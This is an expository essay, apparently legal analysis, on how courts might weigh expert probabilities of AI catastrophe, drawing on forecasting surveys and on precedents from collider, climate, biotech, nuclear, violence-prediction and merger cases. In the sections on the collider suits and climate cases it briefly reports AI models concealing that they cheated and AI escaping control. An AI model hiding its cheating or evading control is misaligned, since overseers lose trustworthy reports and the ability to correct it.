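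Surveys usually take a few minutes, and respondents don't have to defend their answers. The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, had to do much more. Some were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. The institute rewarded them for good forecasts and for arguments that helped others forecast better.

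Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The specialists also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25 percent or less and a quarter giving 12 percent or more. Four months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. If one side had simply overlooked evidence, a long discussion with money at stake should have changed its forecasts.

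By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-range risk were all close to zero. A lawyer therefore can't cite an expert's good short-range record as a reason to believe his or her probability of extinction. The result doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for such questions, because the groups of participants differed little in accuracy, with specialists and superforecasters scoring almost the same.

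The two groups did differ on four questions about progress on tests of AI. The specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for the superforecasters. For example, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent. This is a reason to give slightly less weight to the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe, since people who expect slow progress will expect less danger. But the four questions all concern one fast-moving technology, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and an AI that solves olympiad problems is not necessarily dangerous.

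Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Combining their forecasts helped considerably, but the group's median still showed no advantage over extending the trend. Opposing counsel will probably raise this when cross-examining any expert who relies on personal judgment.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and others. The panel began with 339 experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025)). In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely it was that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 0.3 percent chance by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent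 by 2100 (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026)).

The experts also gave separate estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the fast one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. For the slow scenario, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. For the fast scenario, the figures were 1, 5 and 10 percent (Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The experts' estimates were therefore about five times as high in the fast scenario for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is may be about how fast it will improve, which is easier to check.

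LEAP's experts may underestimate how fast AI will progress. A survey that opened on April 20, 2026 asked them how long the software tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success would be by the end of the year. The figure was then about 1.5 hours, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Most of the rise the experts expected by December had therefore happened by early May. This doesn't prove their forecast wrong, but if they are underestimating how likely the fast world is, their overall probabilities of catastrophe are too low by their own reasoning.

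A panel organized by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology seems far more alarmed, but it defined catastrophe much more broadly than LEAP did. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years (MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*). An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy (IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*). A cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore qualify, whereas LEAP's definition requires more than 800 million deaths.

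Different definitions may not explain everything. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10 percent chance of each would mean an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in five years (1 − 0.9^18). The risks surely overlap, which would lower the figure. But an opposing lawyer could reasonably ask whether the experts believed the chance was anywhere near 85 percent.

The institute also collects forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 12.3 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, more than double the LEAP experts' figure. In July, an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test, but that test, like a human forecaster's record, contains no catastrophes of this kind.

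| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 5% |
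| LEAP experts, 2026, assuming fast progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 10% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | By 2100 | 12.3% |

### The case against giving a number

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of these probabilities has a sound basis. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways.

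One way to estimate a probability is induction, or reasoning from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of many similar drivers. Nobody has a comparable set of cases for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these shows whether people will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

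Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by deduction, which means calculating it from a theory. They have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often a much larger one should occur and how much damage it would do. There is no such theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it.

That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the explanations participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their forecasts and found ordinary speculation, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

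Forecasters usually answer that people should trust their judgment because of their track record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, just as nobody would believe an election forecaster who predicted that aliens were about to land. They also argue that a track record is almost no evidence of how well someone estimates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 percent. That forecaster exaggerates every risk smaller than 1 percent, some of them enormously. Yet if the two predict different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would need to make about a hundred million predictions for there to be a 95 percent chance that the better forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, a common measure of forecasting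 accuracy.

The example is correct but somewhat extreme. Most of those predictions are needed only because one person might, by chance, get easier events than the other. If both people predicted the same events, they would differ only on those with a true probability below 1 percent, and roughly 100,000 predictions would be enough, including about 1,000 of the rare events. That is still far more than any AI expert has made, but a research institute could conceivably collect them. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore difficult but not impossible to detect.

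Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Other biases may make the estimates too low. The superforecasters, for example, have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor set such biases aside because they think the people who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers.

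### The replies

One reply is that subjective probabilities are more than feelings because other people can score them, unlike a bare claim that AI "could be catastrophic," which no outcome would prove wrong. The Brier score, for example, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Someone who gives 80 percent to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. With enough forecasts, people can also check calibration, meaning whether about a fifth of the events given 20 percent happen. A technical product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, argues in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that numbers make people accountable in this way and complement other tools, such as scenario planning.

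This is a good reason to ask experts for probabilities of events whose outcomes will soon be known. It doesn't justify relying on their probabilities of extinction, which nobody will ever score. The best hope was that accuracy on short-term questions would identify whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the tournament has not shown this so far.

Another reply is that refusing to give a probability doesn't avoid the problem, because any decision implies one. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. A company that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance of the disaster were below 1 in 100,000. Similarly, one reader commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if the risk is so uncertain, they can't be confident that restricting AI would be a mistake.

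This reply is convincing for a company or a government, which has to act. It is weaker for a court, which can find that the plaintiff hasn't proved a claim without deciding that the risk is small. It is weaker still for a witness. Russell could describe how AI systems fail and decline to say how likely extinction is, without implying that he has an unstated probability in mind.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has yet shown a reliable method for estimating the probability of extinction from AI, which is the point that matters most under Rule 702. Their critics are right that such estimates can still be worthwhile, because a number shows exactly where people disagree. Narayanan co-wrote LEAP's founding report, and he and Kapoor see value in forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, which can be checked against what happens.

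### What survives for a court

The surveys are good evidence of what experts believe. If an AI company told a jury that no serious scientist worried about losing control of AI, the 2023 survey would be strong evidence against that claim. Nonresponse hardly matters here, because even if everyone who didn't respond thought the risk was zero, hundreds of published researchers would still have put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. The hearsay rule also allows a plaintiff to use a well-known survey to show that a company had been warned. The company could respond with the London survey, in which only about 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry.

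A survey is much weaker evidence that the risk is 5 percent, or any other figure. Averaging many forecasts cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, which is why the median forecast did so well in the tournament. But it can't cancel out a mistake that most of the forecasters share, or supply information that none of them has. Similarly, the Supreme Court recognized in *Kumho Tire* that general acceptance within an unreliable field doesn't show that an expert's testimony is reliable.

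The same objection applies to low numbers. A defense expert who testified that the chance of catastrophe was one in a million would need a reliable method as much as a plaintiff's expert who said 10 percent. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is not better founded than the specialists' 3 percent just because it is smaller. A judge who excludes one side's percentage for lack of a reliable method should exclude the other side's too, unless the other expert used a better method.

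Even an accurate probability might not help a jury, because all the figures in the table concern AI in general, while a lawsuit usually concerns what one company did. If the worldwide risk were exactly 5 percent, a jury would still not know whether the defendant's model had added 4 percentage points to it or none. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed a deeper version of this problem. The risk if people did nothing is easy to define for asteroids but unclear for AI, because developers make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a product.

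Forecasts of smaller and nearer harms avoid some of these problems. The LEAP experts gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. If such an event happened, they gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, which makes the overall chance by then roughly 16 percent. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An expert who gave the 16 percent figure could reason from past accidents and attacks, and within about five years everyone would know whether the event had happened.

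## How have courts handled forecasts of unprecedented harm in other fields?

People asked judges to act on predictions of disaster long before anyone sued over AGI. Some warned that a physics experiment might destroy the Earth, others that a warming climate would wipe out species or that engineered bacteria might spread from a potato field. Texas prosecutors have also asked jurors to impose death sentences partly because a psychiatrist predicted that the defendant would be violent again.

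### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, a few months before the Large Hadron Collider started, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it. CERN, a European research organization, runs the collider, which smashes particles together at almost the speed of light. According to the court's decision in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), the plaintiffs said the collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet, a magnetic particle that would start a runaway reaction, or a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself.

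Sancho and Wagner sued CERN and two American agencies that had helped pay for the collider. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. The government answered with a sworn statement from an Energy Department program manager, who attached CERN's own safety report, which found "no basis for any concerns".

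Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that she had no jurisdiction because the collider was not a "major Federal action", so she did not decide who was right. The United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. She accepted that scientists disagreed and that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she thought it belonged in politics. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reported that the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in 2010 for a different reason, that Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm".

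A German woman asked Germany's Constitutional Court to make her government intervene against experiments at a particle collider. The court rejected her complaint in February 2010 because she had not substantiated it (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). She had given no "coherent account of how her fears would come about", and "overwhelming scientific opinion" held that the experiments were safe, according to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). The judges also held that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from explaining how the collider could cause it.

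An AI expert could meet that requirement more easily. AI researchers can describe step by step how a system might escape control, and they have already seen models take some of the steps, such as concealing that they cheated. An AI company also couldn't claim overwhelming scientific agreement, since many researchers in the 2023 survey thought a catastrophe was a real possibility.

But the physicists could draw on a natural record of similar collisions, a kind of safety evidence that AI developers lack for AGI. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that cosmic rays have always struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions readily destroyed planets, astronomers would see the results.

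### Experts with a stake in the answer

No American court had weighed the evidence, so in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) the law professor Eric Johnson worked out how a judge could do so. He found the *Daubert* questions nearly useless. The only way to confirm the black-hole theory would be to destroy the planet, and years of safe operation would not prove that the next year would be safe. General acceptance favored CERN, but the complaint was that particle physicists as a group had misjudged the risk of their own experiment.

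Finding a neutral expert would also have been difficult. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists use its facilities, and all five members of the group that wrote its safety report worked in its theory division (Johnson, 2017, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*). Experts on the other side also had a stake, since they feared for their lives.

Johnson proposed that a judge who can't check the physics should ask how likely the physicists are to be wrong. The judge would look at how new the underlying theory is, how often it has changed, and how many assumptions and calculations could contain a mistake. The judge would also consider whether group loyalty discourages the physicists from expressing doubt and whether their careers depend on the answer. Lawyers can investigate all of this by questioning scientists under oath and demanding internal documents.

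Johnson drew on the changing safety arguments for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but two years later theorists showed that this collider might. In 2003 CERN argued that any black holes would evaporate, and in 2004 a pioneer of the evaporation theory questioned it. CERN then commissioned a new study, which relied partly on the survival of certain white dwarf stars. Johnson saw signs that the conclusion had come before the analysis, and a CERN theorist, John Ellis, later called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion".

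This evidence is weaker than it looks. Johnson says CERN abandoned the evaporation argument, but Ord and colleagues describe the 2008 study as starting with evaporation and adding two further arguments in case it failed, which is how a careful engineer would respond to a doubt. Ellis also said he was confident because every new worry conflicted with the evidence from cosmic rays, and people who are right for good reasons will also regard a review as a formality.

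Johnson was more persuasive about an earlier collider on Long Island. Four physicists, three of whom planned to use it, calculated that under one set of assumptions the risk of catastrophe was below 1 in 5,000, which they called "a comfortable margin of error". After another physicist, Adrian Kent, criticized their paper, they lowered the limit to 1 in 50,000 and stopped saying what risk was acceptable. Both figures were upper limits, and the true risk may have been far smaller, but physics can't settle how much risk of destroying the Earth is "comfortable". One of the four, Frank Wilczek, later joined a brief that Gillmor considered in the Hawaii case.

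Johnson's approach would suit a case about AGI, since companies usually evaluate their own models before release. A judge could ask who wrote the evaluation, whether that person could have stopped the release and what happened to employees who objected. The plaintiff's experts should face similar questions if they have built careers on warning about AI. But judges would depend on this approach less than in the collider case, because many qualified AI researchers work outside the companies and openly disagree with them. The approach helps a judge decide only how far to trust a safety assurance. Johnson took no position on whether a court should stop the collider.

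### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues put one of Johnson's concerns into numbers. Suppose a report says that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

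Serious mistakes in scientific work are more common than one in a billion. One study estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. An influential safety analysis for the Long Island collider needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 percent chance that the analysis was wrong somewhere. Two researchers did find an error in it, after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than the analysis had assumed, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed.

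The corrected analysis, however, lowered the upper bound on the annual risk from two in a billion to one in a trillion. This illustrates the difficulty with the calculation, which depends on how likely a disaster is if the safety argument fails. If that chance is one in a billion rather than one in a thousand, the overall risk stays at about one in a billion. Ord and colleagues agree that nobody has much idea what that chance is. An expert could therefore use their reasoning to show that a court shouldn't take a tiny figure at face value, but not to prove that the real risk is one in a million.

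The chance that an estimate is wrong matters less for most AGI forecasts, because the probabilities they give aren't tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes the claimed probabilities of AI disaster as "very far from tiny", and a small chance of error hardly changes a total risk near 10 percent. An error could also mean that the estimate is too high. This reasoning would be most useful against a developer who claimed that its safeguards would fail only once in a billion uses.

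### Climate forecasts

Climate scientists have had much more success in court. Quimbee's *Green Mountain Chrysler Plymouth Dodge Jeep v. Crombie* summarizes a 2007 case in which car manufacturers and dealers challenged Vermont's limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. Vermont called James Hansen, the director of a NASA climate institute, to show that it had a strong interest in limiting emissions. He testified about likely species extinctions and the regional effects of warming. The manufacturers asked Judge William Sessions to exclude his testimony under *Daubert*. Sessions refused, and after a trial without a jury he upheld Vermont's rules.

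Hansen reasoned from records of ancient climates, current measurements and computer models. In an article published the year before the trial, he explained that temperature zones were moving toward the poles at about 35 miles a decade, while studies had found that wild species were moving only about 4 miles a decade. Species that could not keep up, or had nowhere left to go, would die out. He was a climate scientist, not a biologist, so he relied on other people's studies for part of his argument. But he could explain how those studies led to his conclusion, which Stuart Russell could not do for the extinction probabilities in his report.

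Hansen also went further than the official consensus. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century. Hansen feared a rise of several meters. The IPCC had said that its range left out rapid changes in ice flow, so he could point to that omission as the reason for the difference. An expert who departs from an official forecast is much easier to believe when the forecasters have acknowledged what their forecast leaves out.

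Climate models have since been tested against observed temperatures, which gives them something close to a known error rate, whereas no forecast of AI has passed a comparable test. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with what happened, as were 14 after the researchers corrected for wrong assumptions about emissions. That correction separates errors about physics from errors about what people would do. Hansen's 1988 projection was among those that ran too warm, largely because some greenhouse gases increased less than he had assumed.

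In *Held v. Montana*, sixteen young people used Montana's constitutional right to a clean and healthful environment to challenge a state law that stopped agencies from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews. Montana's evidence rule is easier to satisfy than the federal one, and the plaintiffs' *Motion to Admit Running Whitlock Report* (Our Children's Trust, 2023) cited the state supreme court's preference for admitting relevant scientific evidence. Judge Kathy Seeley, who heard the case without a jury, found the plaintiffs' scientists "well-qualified" and "credible", and her opinion contains nearly 1,000 references to climate science, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Unpacking the Headline*.

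In *Held v. Montana*, a climate case brought by young plaintiffs, the state barely contested the science. Its lawyers argued that climate policy was for voters and legislators, and they called only three witnesses, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Climate Science on Trial*. The plaintiffs won, and the Montana Supreme Court (2024) affirmed by six votes to one. The court held only that the state could not forbid agencies to consider emissions. No judge had to find that a particular catastrophe would happen, and the ruling did not order anyone to stop drilling or mining.

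The Montana plaintiffs could also point to heat, smoke and drought that they had already experienced, and future warming would bring more of the same. The link between present AI incidents and an AGI catastrophe is much less direct, because a model hiding its cheating is a different kind of event from human extinction. An expert would have to explain why the behavior would become more dangerous in a more capable system, and whether the safeguards would improve as well.

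AI also has no equivalent of the IPCC's long record. The closest is probably the *International AI Safety Report*, which first appeared in 2025 with the support of about 30 countries. It describes wide disagreement among experts about the likelihood of losing control of AI and does not settle on a probability. A lawyer could use it to show that serious scientists consider the danger possible, but not to support a numerical forecast.

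### Regulators and new technology

Some courts have ruled on a new technology without deciding how dangerous it was. In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved a University of California experiment to spray crops with genetically altered bacteria. The bacteria normally help frost form on plants, but scientists had removed the gene responsible. The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued because the bacteria might spread beyond the field. Nobody had deliberately released engineered bacteria in this way before.

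In 1984 a district judge stopped an experiment that would have released bacteria. The appeals court agreed the following year that NIH had not adequately assessed whether it needed a full environmental study, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). NIH had addressed the risk that the bacteria would spread with little more than a statement that few would survive. The judges required NIH to examine this obvious question before approving the release, but they did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. They allowed NIH to keep approving other experiments if it reviewed them properly.

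The university waited about three more years to run its test. Meanwhile, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave a company a permit to test similar bacteria, and a judge upheld the permit in 1986, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). Soon afterward, the EPA suspended the permit because the company had injected the bacteria into trees on its roof without permission. The company and the university both ran their field tests in 1987, and the feared disaster did not follow.

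*Heckler* is an attractive precedent for people worried about AGI. Engineered bacteria can copy themselves and are hard to recall, and the same might be true of an escaped AI system. The plaintiffs also won without having to estimate the probability of harm. But they needed a federal decision to challenge, and there may not be one when a company trains a model with its own money. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies considerable freedom in deciding how much environmental study is enough, so the same suit might be harder to win today.

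Courts are reluctant to second-guess an agency that has examined a risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste would not leak after permanent burial. *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (McChesney, 1983) explains that the appeals court struck down that instruction because it kept the boards from considering how uncertain the prediction was. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). Justice O'Connor wrote that the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where judges should generally be "at their most deferential".

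The Commission had held hearings, disclosed the uncertainty and made pessimistic assumptions on other points, such as that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before burial. O'Connor asked whether it had considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice, not whether its prediction was correct. Nobody yet knows whether it was, because the United States still has no permanent repository for waste from power plants. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission also had to consider what would happen if nobody ever built one.

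A government body that formally assessed an AI system could expect similar deference if someone challenged its decision. The deference would protect a finding that the system was too dangerous to release as well as a finding that it was safe. It would not extend to a company's own risk framework or to an expert witness in a private lawsuit. It would be easier to justify once the agency had built up experience, since the Commission could draw on decades of work in geology and nuclear engineering.

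### Predictions of future violence

Courts have been most willing to admit predictions that a defendant will be violent, although such predictions have a poor record. In Texas, jurors in a capital murder case must decide whether the defendant would probably commit violent crimes in the future. After convicting Thomas Barefoot of killing a police officer in 1978, a jury heard two psychiatrists who had never examined him answer hypothetical questions based on the facts of his case. One, James Grigson, said there was a "one hundred percent and absolute" chance that Barefoot would be violent again. The jury sentenced Barefoot to death.

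In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed psychiatrists to testify at a capital sentencing about whether the defendant would commit violence in the future, although the American Psychiatric Association had told it that such long-term predictions were wrong about two times out of three. Justice White observed that neither Barefoot nor the association claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time". He reasoned that judges and parole boards have to predict behavior constantly, and that jurors could sort good predictions from bad after cross-examination and opposing testimony. Justice Blackmun dissented, warning that jurors would be too impressed by a doctor to discount his testimony.

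Even a fairly accurate method can produce mostly false warnings when the event it predicts is uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 prisoners will be violent, a psychiatrist who correctly identifies 80 percent of them and clears 80 percent of the others will rightly label 80 prisoners as dangerous and wrongly label 180, so about 69 percent of the warnings will be false. That percentage rises as the event becomes rarer. Similarly, a test for dangerous AI systems that seldom makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if very few systems are dangerous.

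Later studies found some skill in predicting violence, but not enough to justify Grigson's certainty. In a 1993 study, Charles Lidz and colleagues followed psychiatric patients for six months after clinicians had assessed them. Of those the clinicians had expected to be violent, 53 percent were, compared with 36 percent of similar patients who had caused no concern. A 2012 review by Seena Fazel and colleagues covered structured risk assessments of almost 25,000 people. Of those judged at moderate or high risk of violence, 41 percent later committed it. The assessments were much better at identifying people who were safe, since 91 percent of those judged low-risk committed no violence.

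The results in death penalty cases look even worse. In 2004 the Texas Defender Service, which represents people facing execution, examined 155 cases in which experts had predicted future violence. Only 5 percent of the prisoners had later committed a serious assault. The organization is not neutral, and close supervision on death row may have prevented some attacks. Forecasts of harm from AI raise the same difficulty. If developers respond to a forecast by adding safeguards and no harm follows, it is hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the safeguards worked.

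The profession and the Texas courts eventually became stricter. The American Psychiatric Association expelled Grigson in 1995 for diagnosing people he hadn't examined and claiming complete certainty. In *Coble v. State* (2010), Texas's highest criminal court found another psychiatrist's prediction unreliable because he used a personal method he had never checked against results. The defendant had spent 18 years on death row without a disciplinary report. The court still upheld his death sentence, concluding that the testimony had not affected the outcome.

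*Barefoot* decided only what the Constitution permits and did not apply Rule 702, so it gives limited help to a lawyer defending an AGI forecast. The lawyer could argue that if the Court let in predictions that were usually wrong, a judge should hardly exclude a careful AI researcher. But Justice Blackmun, who dissented in *Barefoot*, wrote the *Daubert* opinion ten years later. AGI forecasts are also harder to test than predictions of violence. Researchers can measure the error rate of those predictions by following prisoners and counting how many become violent, which nobody can do for human extinction.

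### What made a forecast acceptable?

In all three cases, a government had already decided that a forecast should count. Vermont was defending a law it had passed, the Commission was defending its own rule, and Texas law required jurors to make a prediction. Accuracy does not explain which of these forecasts courts accepted. Hansen had measurements and models, and the nuclear regulators had an official record, but Grigson had little except his own confidence.

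Sancho, Wagner and the German complainant had no such support. They wanted judges to act against an experiment that governments had approved and paid for. The young people in Montana and Rifkin's foundation also opposed the authorities, but they won by asking only that officials consider a danger before deciding.

This suggests that an expert's forecast about AGI would have its best chance where a statute required someone to assess catastrophic risk, because the judge would not have to decide whether the subject belonged in court. A plaintiff who asked a judge to halt an AI training run because of a forecast would be in much the same position as Wagner, though far more scientists would agree with the plaintiff.

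## How do judges choose between forecasts about technology?

Judges have to predict the future of technology more often in business disputes than in lawsuits about disasters. A company that sues over a ruined opportunity wants the profits it would have made, and antitrust law requires judges to predict what a merger or a court order will do to a market. Each side usually brings a qualified expert, and written opinions show what judges rely on when the experts disagree.

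### The dental implant forecast

In 1996 Sargon Enterprises, a small company, hired the University of Southern California (USC) to run a five-year clinical study of its new dental implant. Dentists could fit the implant and its crown on the same day, while the standard product took several steps. USC failed to deliver proper reports, and a jury awarded Sargon $433,000 for breach of contract. Sargon also wanted the profits it would have made if USC had completed the study. Its expert, accountant James Skorheim, estimated them at between $220 million and $1.18 billion.

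The Supreme Court of California's *Sargon v. Univ. Southern Cal* (2012) describes how Skorheim estimated the share of the world market that Sargon, a dental implant company, would have won, and calculated its profits from that. He thought success depended on innovation, clinical studies and outreach to general dentists, but he treated innovation as decisive because virtually every implant company did the other two. He then compared Sargon with the six largest companies, which he considered the real innovators and which made over 80 percent of sales. Under his method, the jury would decide which of them Sargon's implant matched.

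| Company that Sargon matched in innovation | Sargon's market share | Lost profits |
|---|---|---|
| Astra Tech | 3.75% | $220 million |
| Dentsply | 5% | $315 million |
| Biomet 3i | 10% | $606 million |
| Nobel Biocare or Straumann | 20% | $1.18 billion |

Sargon had fewer than 20 employees and about half a percent of the market, and its highest annual profit had been $101,000. In Skorheim's highest scenario, it would have made a profit of $142 million in 2009, about 1,400 times as much. Skorheim could not name any business measure, such as sales or staff, on which Sargon resembled even Astra Tech.

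The main flaw was that the expert's reasoning was circular. He treated the six market leaders as innovative because they sold the most. He dismissed smaller companies' claims to be innovative because their market shares were small, yet he counted Sargon as an innovator even though its share was small too. He also assumed that Sargon would build research and marketing departments from almost nothing, and that its giant competitors would do nothing to stop it.

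The trial judge excluded the forecast after an eight-day hearing, and the state supreme court unanimously upheld his decision. Justice Ming Chin wrote that Skorheim's prediction was "in no way grounded in the past". But he also warned that lost profits always involve some speculation, and that judges should not demand certainty or choose between competing opinions. A company with a revolutionary product could still rely on its own past profits or those of similar companies. Chin distinguished an earlier case in which the court had upheld a $1 million award to a company whose sales had risen from $180,000 to $1.5 million in three years.

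The court accepted that an accountant might calculate fairly precisely what Sargon would have earned with a given market share, but Skorheim had no sound basis for saying that Sargon would reach that share. Many AI forecasts have the same two parts. An expert may explain convincingly what a system that automated all AI research could do, without showing that anyone will build one by a particular date. An expert who relies on a measured trend in AI is in a better position than Skorheim, because the trend shows how the technology has grown so far.

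### When the experts cancel each other out

In 2019, New York and other states sued to stop the phone company T-Mobile from buying its competitor Sprint. Federal law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, so the judge had to predict what would happen to the market.

In *State of New York et al v. Deutsche Telekom AG et al*, Judge Victor Marrero (2019) excluded one forecast before the trial. The states' economist, Carl Shapiro, had studied the share prices of AT&T and Verizon in the five minutes after major news about the disputed phone company merger. The share prices rose when the news was good for the merger, which Shapiro took as a sign that it would raise phone prices. Marrero found too wide a gap between this small amount of data and the conclusion, and questioned why Shapiro had left out the original announcement of the merger. In the same order, Marrero excluded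 studies of mergers in foreign phone markets because the lawyers would have spent too long arguing over whether those markets were comparable.

The remaining experts presented engineering and economic models. The states' models predicted higher prices, and the companies' models predicted lower ones. In *Decision and Order*, Marrero (2020) complained that antitrust cases turn a judge into "a fortuneteller", and found that the two sides' models "essentially cancel each other out". He still considered each expert's evidence, but relied more on what executives had said and done, and on how credible they seemed in court. He compared this to deciding on bail, where a judge has to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime.

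Marrero allowed the merger because he concluded that T-Mobile was unlikely to stop competing hard soon afterward and that Sprint was too weak to remain a strong competitor alone. He also believed that DISH, a satellite television company, would build a new national phone network and take Sprint's place.

Conduct can reveal things that a model leaves out, such as whether a company has already spent money on a plan. But *Telecommunications Industry Continues Consolidation* (2020) points out that Marrero also relied on executives' statements, and that the executives of the merging companies wanted the deal. Even a sincere executive can be wrong about what a company will do.

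His prediction about DISH held up for a few years, and DISH met a 2023 deadline to cover 70 percent of the US population. But in 2025 its parent company, EchoStar, agreed to sell much of its radio spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX, and began to rely on other companies' networks to serve its customers. An executive's commitment may therefore be weak evidence of what a market will look like five years later, though these events don't show that the states' models were right about prices.

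Few judges rely on experts as little as Marrero did. *Cancel Culture*, a survey of how much judges rely on economists in antitrust cases, uses his decision as its best example of low reliance. At the other extreme, the court in a case about the grocery chain Whole Foods drew on experts to define the market and predict the merger's effects. If a judge followed Marrero in a case about AGI, the developer's behavior could matter more than either side's expert. For example, a company would struggle to convince the court that its model was safe if it had refused to let its own staff use it unsupervised.

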